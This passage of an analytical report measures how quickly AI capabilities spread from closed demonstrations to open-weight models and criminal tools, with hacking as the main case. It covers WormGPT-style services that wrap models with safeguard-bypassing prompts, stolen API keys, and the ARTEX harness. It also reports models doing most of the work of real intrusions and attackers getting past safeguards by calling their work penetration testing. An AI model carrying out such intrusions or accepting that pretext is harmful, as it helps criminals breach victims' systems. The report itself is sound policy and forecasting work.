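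Moonshot can still earn money from K3 after releasing it, because the model is so large that most users will have to pay someone to run it, and Moonshot is an obvious choice. DeepSeek became famous through an open release and can use that fame to attract investors. It has reportedly just raised $15 billion from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Alibaba has a large cloud business, so it can earn money by renting out the computers on which people run its free models. Amazon, a newer supplier of open weights, can do the same, and it also wants to avoid depending on other companies' models. Mistral, in Paris, sells to European businesses and governments that want to run AI on their own machines without relying on an American provider.

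Publishing a model's weights also suits a company that is short of chips. Epoch AI notes that developers with little computing power struggle to serve many users. When the weights are public, other companies can serve some of those users on their own hardware, and the developer still gets the reputation.

### Reasons to stop

These motives can weaken as a company succeeds. A developer that is behind needs the attention an open release brings, but one whose model people would pay for loses revenue by giving it away. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". By April 2026 Meta was reportedly preparing to keep its next model closed, and it then announced that open versions would follow "eventually". Alibaba had also begun to keep more of its models closed. Moonshot's K3 is an important exception, since it was close to the best models when Moonshot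 released it openly.

A chip shortage would mostly make the open models worse rather than stop developers from releasing them. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Chinese developers can rent chips abroad or smuggle them, and domestic production may eventually catch up, but Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

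The Chinese government could stop publication much more abruptly. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of banned and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) requires exporters to register transfers of these technologies from that day until the final list takes effect. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that the draft covers any large model that has more than two trillion parameters, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

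According to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026), K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max exceed the limit on parameters. GLM-5.3 is well under that limit and probably under the limit on computing too. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 40 billion active parameters would have to train on about 420 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, and recent open models have trained on tens of trillions. This estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, but the gap is large. GLM-5.3, the strongest open model for hacking, would therefore come under these limits mainly through its rank.

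The draft also targets hacking directly. It would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restrict technology for finding software flaws with AI. The effect of these rules depends largely on whether officials apply them to a general-purpose model that is good at both.

The draft rules would barely slow an ordinary open release. *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (China's Ministry of Commerce, 2026) promises automatic licences for open-source AI, which should let a company export almost as soon as it files its report. Technology that is already public is exempt. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had reportedly registered and received permission for open-source release.

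The controls matter more for what they would let Beijing do later. In July, officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the leadership wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that the October draft shows Beijing can cut off the supply of open models. Beijing couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded.

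Washington has less power over publication. The Trivium China Podcast says Beijing limits how Chinese open models leave China, while Washington limits how they enter the United States. Z.ai and Moonshot would lose customers if Washington restricted the use of their models, which could eventually make publishing less attractive, but criminals would ignore the restrictions. American companies can also make distillation harder by closing fraudulent accounts. They have no similar remedy when a developer buys recorded conversations from third parties, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers much harder to block.

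### Technology or choice?

If the lag depends on technology, it won't make much difference if a few companies stop publishing their models, because somebody else will soon be able to publish the same thing. Cloutier and colleagues take this view, writing that "nothing stays secret forever". If the lag depends on choice, the lags of the past two years tell us little about a future in which those companies stop. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leans towards choice in *Import AI 465*. He writes that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies whose systems can be controlled, an assumption that publishing K3's weights would overturn.

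Both can be written into one formula:

*lag to open release = the smallest value, among all developers, of (months to build + months withheld)*

Suppose three companies reach a capability after five, six and twelve months, and each publishes it immediately. The lag is five months. It rises only to six if the fastest company stops publishing, but to twelve if the two fastest both stop. When others are close behind, one company stopping alone has little effect on the lag, though several stopping together can have a large one.

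Capabilities that stayed closed for a long time are the best test of whether open versions are delayed by a lack of ability or an unwillingness to publish, and the evidence is mixed. GPT-3 had no open equivalent for 33 months. DeepMind had built a better model within seven months but chose not to publish it, so a second company had the technology for at least 26 months before an open equivalent appeared. EleutherAI's volunteers would have published such a model, but they couldn't afford to build one.

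With convincing voice clones, the delay before an open release was more clearly a choice. ElevenLabs was selling cloned voices within weeks of Microsoft's VALL-E paper, but a comparable open model took about two years to appear. The computing required was modest, and a company that could charge for the capability had little reason to give it away.

A technical limit, rather than reluctance to release them, seems to explain why open models lag at long attacks on whole networks. Z.ai and Moonshot were both willing to publish their models in 2026, but no open model had matched Mythos Preview at these attacks by the end of October.

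The lag in exploit building was also mostly technical. Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 model 129 days after Mythos Preview and planned to hold the weights for 14 more, so deliberate withholding made up only about a tenth of the lag. It was that small because a company near the frontier wanted to publish. When Meta, another such company, drew back from open releases, Chinese developers had already taken its place, and the gap hardly grew. But four of the six main suppliers of open models are now Chinese, and one decision in Beijing could stop all four from releasing them. The lag would then depend on how long Mistral, Amazon or a newcomer took to reach the same level, which could be much longer than five months.

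## From downloadable model to tool in criminal use

In June 2021 the volunteer group EleutherAI released GPT-J, a small open-weight language model that could write a passable business email. Fraudsters could have used it immediately, but the first well-known criminal product built on it, a chatbot called WormGPT, went on sale about two years later. By then ChatGPT had made AI chatbots famous, and a seller had added a chat interface to GPT-J, which hadn't improved since its release, and started charging for it.

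### What a seller adds to a model

A seller can spare customers most of the work of running a model by offering an installer, a website or a messaging-app bot. The seller has also already removed or bypassed the model's safeguards, so it no longer refuses requests.

For hacking, the most useful way to package a model is in a harness, also called a framework. A harness is a program that gives the model tools, records what it has tried and feeds the result of each step back to it. This lets the model work toward a goal for hours instead of answering one question at a time, as a chatbot does.

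The seller must then find customers and get paid. Sellers of hacking services mostly advertise on forums and Telegram channels and take payment in cryptocurrency. Nudify services reached far more people, partly by advertising on mainstream social networks. A business that depends on a known seller is fragile. For example, WormGPT's seller closed the service in August 2023, blaming the publicity, after a journalist had identified him.

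### WormGPT and its successors

The security company SlashNext described WormGPT in July 2023. The seller offered it from about €60 a month and said it ran on GPT-J. SlashNext had it write a fraudulent email to an account manager and found the result persuasive. But GPT-J was far weaker than the ChatGPT of the time, and some buyers complained they had wasted their money.

Imitators such as FraudGPT, at $200 a month, followed within weeks. Many had no model of their own. In 2024 the security company Trend Micro described services that passed the customer's question to a commercial chatbot, along with text meant to stop it from refusing. In 2025 another company, Cato Networks, examined two newer bots that used the WormGPT name. One ran on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral.

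The broadest count, by a team at Indiana University, covered 212 malicious services found in 2023. The team identified eight existing models behind them, including closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the services were custom chatbots on ordinary public platforms, so their makers didn't need a server or a criminal forum.

The launch of a new "criminal AI" is therefore poor evidence that a new capability has spread. A wrapper around an old open model can look new while offering something that has been free for years. If the wrapper uses a closed model, customers get whatever that model can do with no diffusion lag, but they lose access when the developer closes the account.

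Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* that by June 2026 criminals were buying purpose-built malicious models, prompts for getting past safeguards and stolen access to commercial models. Roye Bass of the security company Halcyon told Axios that GLM-5.2 let attackers build such tools themselves. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security said that much of the AI-written attack code researchers had found in real use wasn't very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI at the scale they wanted.

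### Using a closed model under someone else's name

Companies that use a closed model get an API key, a password that lets their software send requests and identifies the account to bill. A thief with the key can use the model at the owner's expense. In January 2025 Microsoft revealed a lawsuit against a group that had collected customers' exposed keys to its AI services and resold the access, with instructions for producing forbidden content. Buyers used the access to make fake sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

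The theft is now partly automated. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes decoy servers that offered fake credentials for Amazon's cloud. Over six days from 29 August, one operator took 53 of these credentials and tried each on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it. The operator always requested the cheapest model, possibly only to test whether the credentials worked.

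Greig (2026) reports in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* that Amazon found a larger operation, in which groups linked to China were stealing credentials for AI models and using the stolen access to search for more.

Some attackers don't need a stolen key. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. It estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Anthropic could investigate because the requests passed through its servers. It banned the accounts and warned the victims.

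Security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks this kind of record-keeping had held attackers back. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that anyone who hacked with a closed model risked exposing their targets and methods afterwards, and that GLM-5.2 removed this risk because a gang could run it privately on eight data-centre chips. He predicts a black market in harnesses and hosted open models.

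The prediction about harnesses came true quickly, but it is less clear whether fear of logging was important. Criminals who rent an open model from a hosting company can still leave records there. Those who use stolen keys leave records under another customer's name, which hinders investigators somewhat but doesn't hide what the criminals did.

### ARTEX

ARTEX, the harness that became best known in 2026, began as a free tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says it appeared on GitHub in July, though Greig says August. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and ARTEX has AI agents carry out the steps. It connects to a model that the user chooses and contains none of its own.

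Criminals were using it by August at the latest. The FBI says ARTEX was used to steal personal data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. It also links the tool to an attack on customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company, that gave access to more than 2,250 other organisations' systems. Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a reprint of the same alert, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those systems, so it is safer to treat 2,250 as the number of organisations targeted than the number breached.

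ARTEX's developer, who said he had intended it for authorised tests, withdrew it on 8 October. By then other people had copied it, and a paid version was on sale. Researchers found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), citing The Hacker News, gives a count over a longer period: 8,427 panels between 1 June and 24 November, 90% of them first found after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, and an installation that changed address might be counted twice. Even so, withdrawing the original clearly didn't stop people from installing the tool, whereas WormGPT's customers lost their service when the seller quit.

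The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once, and that some attacks went from first contact to privileged access in under three hours. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that ARTEX left its control panel open to the internet by default, often with the default password, and that many operators never changed this. This lends some support to the FBI's claim about expertise, because a skilled intruder would be less likely to make that mistake.

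Attackers sometimes need to give a model very little direction. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the model had found and exploited a flaw. Loui, quoted in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), said that such attackers often use older models.

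The FBI's evidence supports this. On the ARTEX installations it could examine, attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI considers these models capable enough, fairly cheap and free of noticeable safeguards when the user presents the work as penetration testing. ARTEX can also use Claude, GPT, GLM and Kimi, but the attackers generally did not pick the model that scored best in laboratory hacking tests.

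### The rise in attacks in the autumn of 2026

Reports of actual attacks changed quickly between September and December. On 22 September, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. According to Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), the company's threat researchers wrote that same month that only the more advanced attackers were beginning to move from asking a chatbot for help to using agents.

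In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on 24 November, three of the agency's officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. They attributed the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks" such as ARTEX, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officials said none of the weaknesses were new and the frameworks gave a typical attacker no new capability. The frameworks worked faster, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They also made a lot of noise, which made them easy to detect.

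| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 June | Z.ai releases GLM-5.2 |
| July | ARTEX appears on GitHub |
| August | Earliest criminal use of ARTEX known to the FBI |
| About 28 August | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| September | Start of the rise that the NCSC later reports |
| 22 September | Martin reports no rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches |
| 8 October | ARTEX's developer withdraws it |
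| 24 November | The NCSC reports the rise |
| 5 December | The FBI extends its warning from ARTEX to AI attack tools in general |

The September and November reports don't necessarily contradict each other. Victims often discover an intrusion weeks after it happens, and a rise that began in September might have been too small to notice on the 22nd.

The rise began just after GLM-5.3's release, but the timing doesn't establish the cause, because a popular harness and two strong open models appeared within three months. Other evidence makes GLM-5.3 a less likely cause. The model stood out for its ability to build exploits, which attackers hardly need for known weaknesses that the victim could have fixed, and the FBI found attackers mainly using DeepSeek's cheaper models. AI-assisted attacks had also begun earlier. On 19 August, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*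 (Greig, 2026) reported that US agencies had found hackers preparing AI-written scripts for use against industrial equipment.

Packaging alone can't explain the wave either. The security company Check Point warned in September 2025 that criminals were discussing HexStrike, an earlier open framework, but no similar wave followed. Most likely, the cheap models had become good enough by mid-2026 to make a harness worth running. Testing this would require running the same harness with cheap models from 2025 and 2026 against the same set of known weaknesses.

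If Anthropic's November 2025 report counts as the first demonstration of a largely automated intrusion, a packaged tool was in criminal use about nine months later, only one month after ARTEX's release. WormGPT, by contrast, went on sale two years after the open release of its underlying model.

Part of the apparent rise may come from better recognition. Agentic tools often label their own traffic, sometimes with the word "artex". Once security companies had published these labels, victims could identify attacks they would previously have blamed on an ordinary hacker. McCarthy and Ramati, of the cloud security company Wiz, linked nine disclosed incidents in late October and counted another 20 in the following three weeks. Some of the later victims may have recognised or disclosed an attack because the subject was in the news.

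Wiz also received three times as many requests for help with incidents. This is better evidence of a real rise, because a company under attack asks for help whether or not it recognises the tool. However, the figure comes from one vendor that sells protection, and it may include attacks without AI. Attacks can also go uncounted, because attackers can remove the labels and quieter tools would leave fewer traces.

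The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) called ARTEX "one example of a broader shift" towards largely automated attacks. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI. The FBI said that campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations around the world, including governments and police forces, but it did not say how many incidents there had been. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the FBI named no agencies or perpetrators and announced no arrests, but CISA, the US cyber defence agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

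Together, these reports make a real increase very likely, but they don't show its size. McCarthy and Ramati caution that attacks with ARTEX come from many unrelated operators. Agencies would have to publish two monthly figures to allow a usable estimate: the total number of intrusions, counted the same way before and after September, and the number in which investigators found that an AI agent was used.

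### What else the crime needs

Breaking into a network doesn't by itself make money. A ransomware gang also has to choose a victim who can pay, then negotiate, collect the ransom and launder it. A fraudster with a perfect cloned voice still needs the victim's phone number, a believable story and a bank account in somebody else's name. According to ThreatRoundup, people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks even when ARTEX does the hacking.

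A rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea of how much these other steps matter. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

*1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

If hacking takes half of a gang's working time and AI makes it ten times faster, the gang can commit only about 1.8 times as many crimes. Even instant hacking would at most double the number. If hacking takes 90% of the time, a tenfold speed-up allows about 5.3 times as many. These shares are invented, and the real ones differ from crime to crime. Stealing passwords or personal data to sell in bulk takes few steps after the break-in, so it should grow faster than extortion, which requires negotiating with each victim.

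AI can also speed up the remaining steps. Amazon found one group using live deepfakes to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks for customers. Accounts obtained this way are useful for moving stolen money. Saxe expects models to conduct long romance and investment scams with little supervision, so a person would no longer need to spend weeks winning each victim's trust.

### Digital files and physical materials

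Abuse that produces a digital file spreads fastest because the model's output is almost the finished product. Someone who generates a fake nude only has to post it. A second picture costs almost nothing to make, and the person who made the first can share the whole method with a stranger by sending a link. Hacking takes more steps, but those also happen on computers.

Attackers also learn immediately whether their software has worked. David Chismon of the NCSC stressed this advantage in the argument Martin reported in September. A failed attempt usually uses a little computing time, and the agent can try again at once.

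Biology is the usual contrast, because practical skills and a stocked laboratory can't be shared as a file. A model may explain a laboratory procedure well, but the reader still needs materials, equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text. An experiment can take weeks and fail for unclear reasons, and each new attempt uses more materials. Suppliers can refuse an order, and the work may injure the person doing it.

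In a randomised trial by the research group Active Site in mid-2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with language models and others with only the internet. About 5% of the people with models completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those with models did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and models have improved a great deal since then.

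For abuse of this kind, the release date of an open model is much less useful for predicting when anyone could carry it out. The longer delay is no reason to worry less, because one success could do far more harm than thousands of fraudulent emails. The delay could also shrink even if models didn't improve, if automated laboratories or less careful suppliers made the physical steps easier to buy.

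## The estimates combined

Across the cases, which range from face swapping to hacking, the median lag from first demonstration to open release is about eight and a half months, based on 17 finished cases. The median is 17 to 20 months for consumer-grade open availability, based on nine finished cases, and about nine months for a commodity tool, based on five.

Numbers in brackets in the table are months since the first demonstration. A plus sign marks a case that was still unfinished (censored) on 8 December 2026, and a dash means no usable date. ChatGPT and similar chatbots don't count as commodity tools here, because their safeguards block much of the harmful use.

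| Capability and threshold | First demonstration | Open release | Consumer-grade | Commodity tool | Confidence in dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a real face's expression | June 2016 | December 2019 (42) | – | – | Low |
| Face swap from many pictures | Autumn 2017 | Late 2017 (under 3) | January 2018 (3) | – | Medium |
| Voice clone from seconds of speech, any quality | February 2018 | June 2019 (16) | Mid-2019 (17) | – | High for open release |
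| Face swap from one photograph | August 2019 | By 2021 (at most 28) | May 2023 (45) | August 2019, preset clips only (0) | Low |
| Fluent text, GPT-3 | May 2020 | March 2023 (33) | March 2023 (33) | – | High |
| Pictures from captions, DALL·E | January 2021 | April 2022 (15) | September 2022 (20) | November 2022 (23) | Medium |
| Short programs, 29% on HumanEval | July 2021 | March 2022 (8.5) | – | – | High |
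| Short programs, 47% on HumanEval | March 2022 | August 2023 (17) | – | – | High |
| Realistic pictures, DALL·E 2 | April 2022 | August 2022 (4.5) | September 2022 (5) | November 2022 (8) | Medium |
| Voice clone that listeners accept | January 2023 | October 2024 (21) | October 2024 (21) | By January 2024 (at most 12) | Low |
| General ability, GPT-4 | March 2023 | July 2024 (16) | June 2024, on other tests (15) | – | Medium |
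| Reasoning, o1-preview | September 2024 | May 2025 (8.5) | July 2025 (10.5) | – | Medium |
| Agent work, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | April 2026 (4.8) | – | – | Medium |
| Largely automated intrusion | November 2025 | – | – | August 2026 (9) | Low |
| Completing a long attack scenario | December 2025 | July 2026 (7.5) | None known (11+) | – | Medium |
| Narrow hacking tasks, Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | June 2026 (4) | None known (10+) | – | High |
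| Building exploits, Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August 2026 (4.7) | None known (8+) | None known (8+) | High for open release |
| Attacking a network with basic hardening, Mythos 5 | June 2026 | November 2026 (5) | None known (5+) | – | Medium |
| Attacking a well-secured network, GPT-6 Astra | 1 December 2026 | None (0+) | None (0+) | None (0+) | High |
| Fake nudes from a photograph | Not definable | – | – | June 2019 | – |
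| Passable fraudulent email, GPT-J | Not established | June 2021 | – | July 2023 | – |

The row for Mythos 5 comes from new tests by the UK's AISI. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) compares the two models on three simulated networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) gives the scores. On the first network, which imitates a small company that follows baseline security guidance, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the 23-step attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On average, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached step 20 and Mythos 5 reached step 19. Ten attempts each are too few to rule out a modest difference between the models.

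### Three medians and how far to trust them

For open release, the middle half of the 17 lags runs from 4.8 to 17 months. The cases aren't independent, because six concern general language models or programming, four concern hacking, and the same few companies recur in both groups. If we take the median within each of five families (voices, faces, pictures, language and code, hacking) and then the median of those five, we get 12 months instead of eight and a half. Twelve months is the better starting guess for a kind of capability nobody has tracked before.

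The nine finished consumer-grade cases have a median of 17 months and range from 3 to 45. Five hacking cases are unfinished, and leaving them out would bias the result downwards. The usual correction, the Kaplan–Meier method, keeps each unfinished case in the count for as long as someone has observed it. At every finished lag, it multiplies the share still waiting by (1 − 1/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases still under observation. The newest case, GPT-6 Astra, drops out before the first finished lag, so the count starts at 13:

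*12/13 × 11/12 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 = 0.49*

The share drops below half at 17 months, so the median hardly changes. But the case at 17 months is the 2019 voice-cloning program, which required some familiarity with programming tools, and the next case is at 20 months. There may also be untested small models that hack well.

Consumer-grade software often followed soon after open release. For voice cloning, GPT-3-level text and realistic images, it arrived within about a month. Face swapping from one photograph took at least 17 months because someone had to package the available code. For exploits, the obstacle is model size, and more than three months after GLM-5.3's release, no model that fits on a gaming graphics card is known to match it.

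The lags for the five commodity tools are 0, 8, 9, at most 12 and 23 months, and the Lensa app is the endpoint for two of them. Their median lag is shorter than the median for home software, partly because companies sold voice clones and single-photograph face swaps before comparable software was free to download.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

Cases first shown before 2022 took a median of 16 months to reach open release, and those first shown since then took six. The median also falls under other reasonable choices of threshold and starting point. Where two dates are defensible, using the stricter one gives medians of about 20 and 8 months, and using the more lenient one gives 15 and 5.

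The difference between the two periods is not decisive. In a rank test, a difference this large would arise about one time in eight if the 17 lags were assigned to the periods at random. The mix of cases has also changed. All four finished hacking cases are recent, and without them the later median is 12 months. Among the media capabilities alone, the five older cases have a median of 16 months, while the two since 2022 took 4.5 and 21 months, so there is no real evidence that media capabilities now spread faster.

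The completed lags for recent capabilities also look short, because the slower ones have not reached open release yet and so are not counted. It is fairer to take only capabilities at least a year old and count how many reached open release within 12 months. Two of the seven from before 2022 did, as did three of the six since then. Thirteen cases are too few to show whether the pace has changed.

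Language models offer better evidence because people have repeatedly measured how far open models lag behind closed ones, but the results depend on the measure. yaroslavvb found that the lag fell from 9.8 months in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, to 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That calculation relies on a single index, which ranks older and weaker models unreliably because it is built around today's hard tests. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, averaged 18 measures from the same testing company and found that the lag held steady at just under five months. Epoch AI, using its own index, measured a lag of three months in 2025 and four in 2026.

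Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest claim that the lag is shrinking. They say it halves with each era. Their first era starts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which open models took nearly 17 months to match. But their scores also show DeepSeek V3 almost level with GPT-4o in December 2024, at 94.1 against 95.5, about seven months after GPT-4o's release. If that pair is used to measure the first era, the lag was no longer than the 8.5 months of the second era, so it did not halve.

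In hacking, AISI found that the gap between open models and the frontier narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in July 2026, and in December it judged that the gap had "broadly held". Open language models most likely caught up considerably between GPT-3 and 2025 and have trailed by a fairly steady 4–8 months since.

Results from a single model, Kimi K3, can still support the view that open-weight models are close behind the frontier or the view that they are far behind it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that in April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. Kimi K3 also completed it, once in ten runs, and its weights came out 3.6 months after Mythos Preview. But *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on the exploit test, while the top American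 models averaged 76.2%.

### Waiting for science and waiting for copies

Lags of five years or more usually include both the time before anyone gets a capability to work well and the time an open model then takes to match it. Baidu's crude voice clones appeared in February 2018, but no one, open or closed, published a convincing clone from a few seconds of speech until VALL-E, 59 months later. A convincing open model took another 21 months, which made the total lag 80 months.

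| Capability | Crude demonstration to convincing one | Convincing one to open release |
|---|---|---|
| Voice cloning | 59 months | 21 months |
| Pictures from captions | Nearly 6 years | 4.5 months |
| Face swap from many pictures | None | Under 3 months |
| Fluent text, GPT-3 | Not measured | 33 months |

The second wait can't be predicted from the first, because research can stall for years and then finish suddenly, while copying depends on money and on someone's willingness to publish. Copying can also be slow, as it was for GPT-3, which had no open equivalent for 33 months. A forecaster should therefore use only the second column when the demonstration already does what a criminal would need.

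### A forecast for the hardest hacking range

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, in every completed run. The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The models had to gain administrative control of the research systems, and AISI did not plant any route to it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

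The test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was defending the network, one important Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. The test is still a clear threshold, and the forecast here is for the first open-weight model to solve Zero Energy in at least half its runs.

The best reference cases are the six finished ones since September 2024, all of them language models: 4, 4.7, 4.8, 5, 7.5 and 8.5 months. If the next lag comes from the same distribution as the previous *n*, the chance that it falls between the shortest and the longest of them is

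*(n − 1) / (n + 1)*

For six cases, that is 5/7, or 71%. Counting from 1 December, the window runs from April to mid-August 2027, with a median in late April.

Long attacks have taken 5 and 7.5 months to spread, longer than short tasks, which argues for a later date. But GPT-6 Astra was public in October, so rivals could study it at least five weeks before AISI's announcement, which argues for an earlier one. According to Faisal, Kimi K3.1 Pro failed Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 22%. Even complete failure doesn't show that success is far off, since GPT-5.6 Sol also failed every attempt and OpenAI's next generation always succeeded.

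Size shouldn't delay the large open version much. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes K3.1 Pro as a three-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot made by training K3 further. This took three months from K3's release, so another large improvement might not require a new base model either.

Supplier behaviour matters more. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking data before releasing the weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 on the ranges and refused none of AISI's tasks. The cut may have weakened it at building exploits, which AISI didn't test, but attacks on networks draw heavily on general software skill. China's draft export rules haven't stopped releases so far either. K3.1 Pro is well over their limit of two trillion parameters, and its weights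 came out in November, after the interim registration rule began. A real ban would remove most of the likely suppliers at once. A one-in-five chance of a long delay from that or a similar cause seems reasonable, though no data support that exact number.

| Stage | Best guess | Range with about an 80% chance | Main reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | June 2027 | April 2027 to March 2028 | Six recent lags, plus the risk that suppliers stop |
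| Consumer-grade open availability | Mid-2028 | December 2027 to December 2029 | The model must shrink about 75-fold |
| Commodity tool | July 2027 | April 2027 to mid-2028 | Harnesses already accept new models |

The consumer-grade estimate is the weakest. K3.1 Pro is about 75 times too large for a gaming card. Gemma 2 caught up with a version of GPT-4 despite a similar difference in size, but only on exam questions and in public votes, which are much less demanding than a day of independent hacking. Speed is another obstacle. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would take a home computer averaging 100 tokens a second more than eight days. An attacker could accept the wait, but a long run gives defenders more time to notice.

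A commodity tool could appear within weeks of an open release because ARTEX and its copies connect to whichever model the user chooses. Price is unlikely to stop many buyers, since a successful K3.1 Pro run on one of the new ranges cost about $42. The tool might even appear before the open release, through stolen access to a closed model, if its sellers could get past the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

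AISI's own expectation, as Faisal reports it, is that today's closed frontier will probably reach open weights during 2027.

### How earlier forecasts for Mythos-level hacking fared

On 22 May 2026, Anthropic's researchers predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, between late November 2026 and May 2027. Nathan Lambert's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, written for Interconnects in the week of the April announcement, estimated that open models usually follow those from closed laboratories by 6 to 18 months. At that pace, an open model at the level of Mythos Preview would arrive between October 2026 and October 2027.

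Open release came at or before the early edge of these forecasts. GLM-5.3 nearly tied with Mythos Preview at building exploits after 4.7 months. K3.1 Pro matched the newer Mythos 5 at attacking networks, and its weights appeared just under seven months after Mythos Preview's announcement. Both dates fall before Anthropic's window, and only K3.1 Pro's falls inside Lambert's.

A more elaborate method would have given a less accurate forecast. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. Adding that lead to AISI's gap of 4 to 7 months would have produced a forecast of March to June 2027. This calculation assumes that open developers keep to the old trend after a closed model has jumped ahead of it, but they didn't keep to it. AISI declined to make this sort of extrapolation in July.

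Lambert's second point, that far fewer people could run such a model than download it, has held up better. He guessed that Mythos had about eight trillion parameters and would need around 100 data-centre chips, costing roughly $10,000 a day in total, though he stressed that these numbers were rough. GLM-5.3 has less than a tenth as many parameters, and its predecessor, which has the same base model, ran on eight chips. At Lambert's price per chip, eight would cost about $800 a day, which a criminal gang can afford but most teenagers can't. If "widely available" means able to run on a home computer, the question is still open.

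These outcomes are only a mild reason to lean towards the early half of the range for Zero Energy. Exploits and network attacks are two results from one field in one year, and both depended on Chinese companies that wanted to publish.

### Where the numbers don't apply

AISI warned in July that its tests covered only hacking and that nobody should infer anything about other capabilities from them. The caution makes sense, because a computer can quickly check whether an exploit works, but not whether a months-long fraud or a laboratory procedure does. The table has no finished case in biology or chemistry.

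General ability scores are a poor substitute for testing the capability in question. Franzen reported that the open model K3.1 Pro had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. But K3.1 Pro failed to break into a network that GPT-6 Astra broke into every time. A short lag can also hide how far ahead the leaders are. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports a lag of 93 days on another index, but K3.1 Pro still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index.

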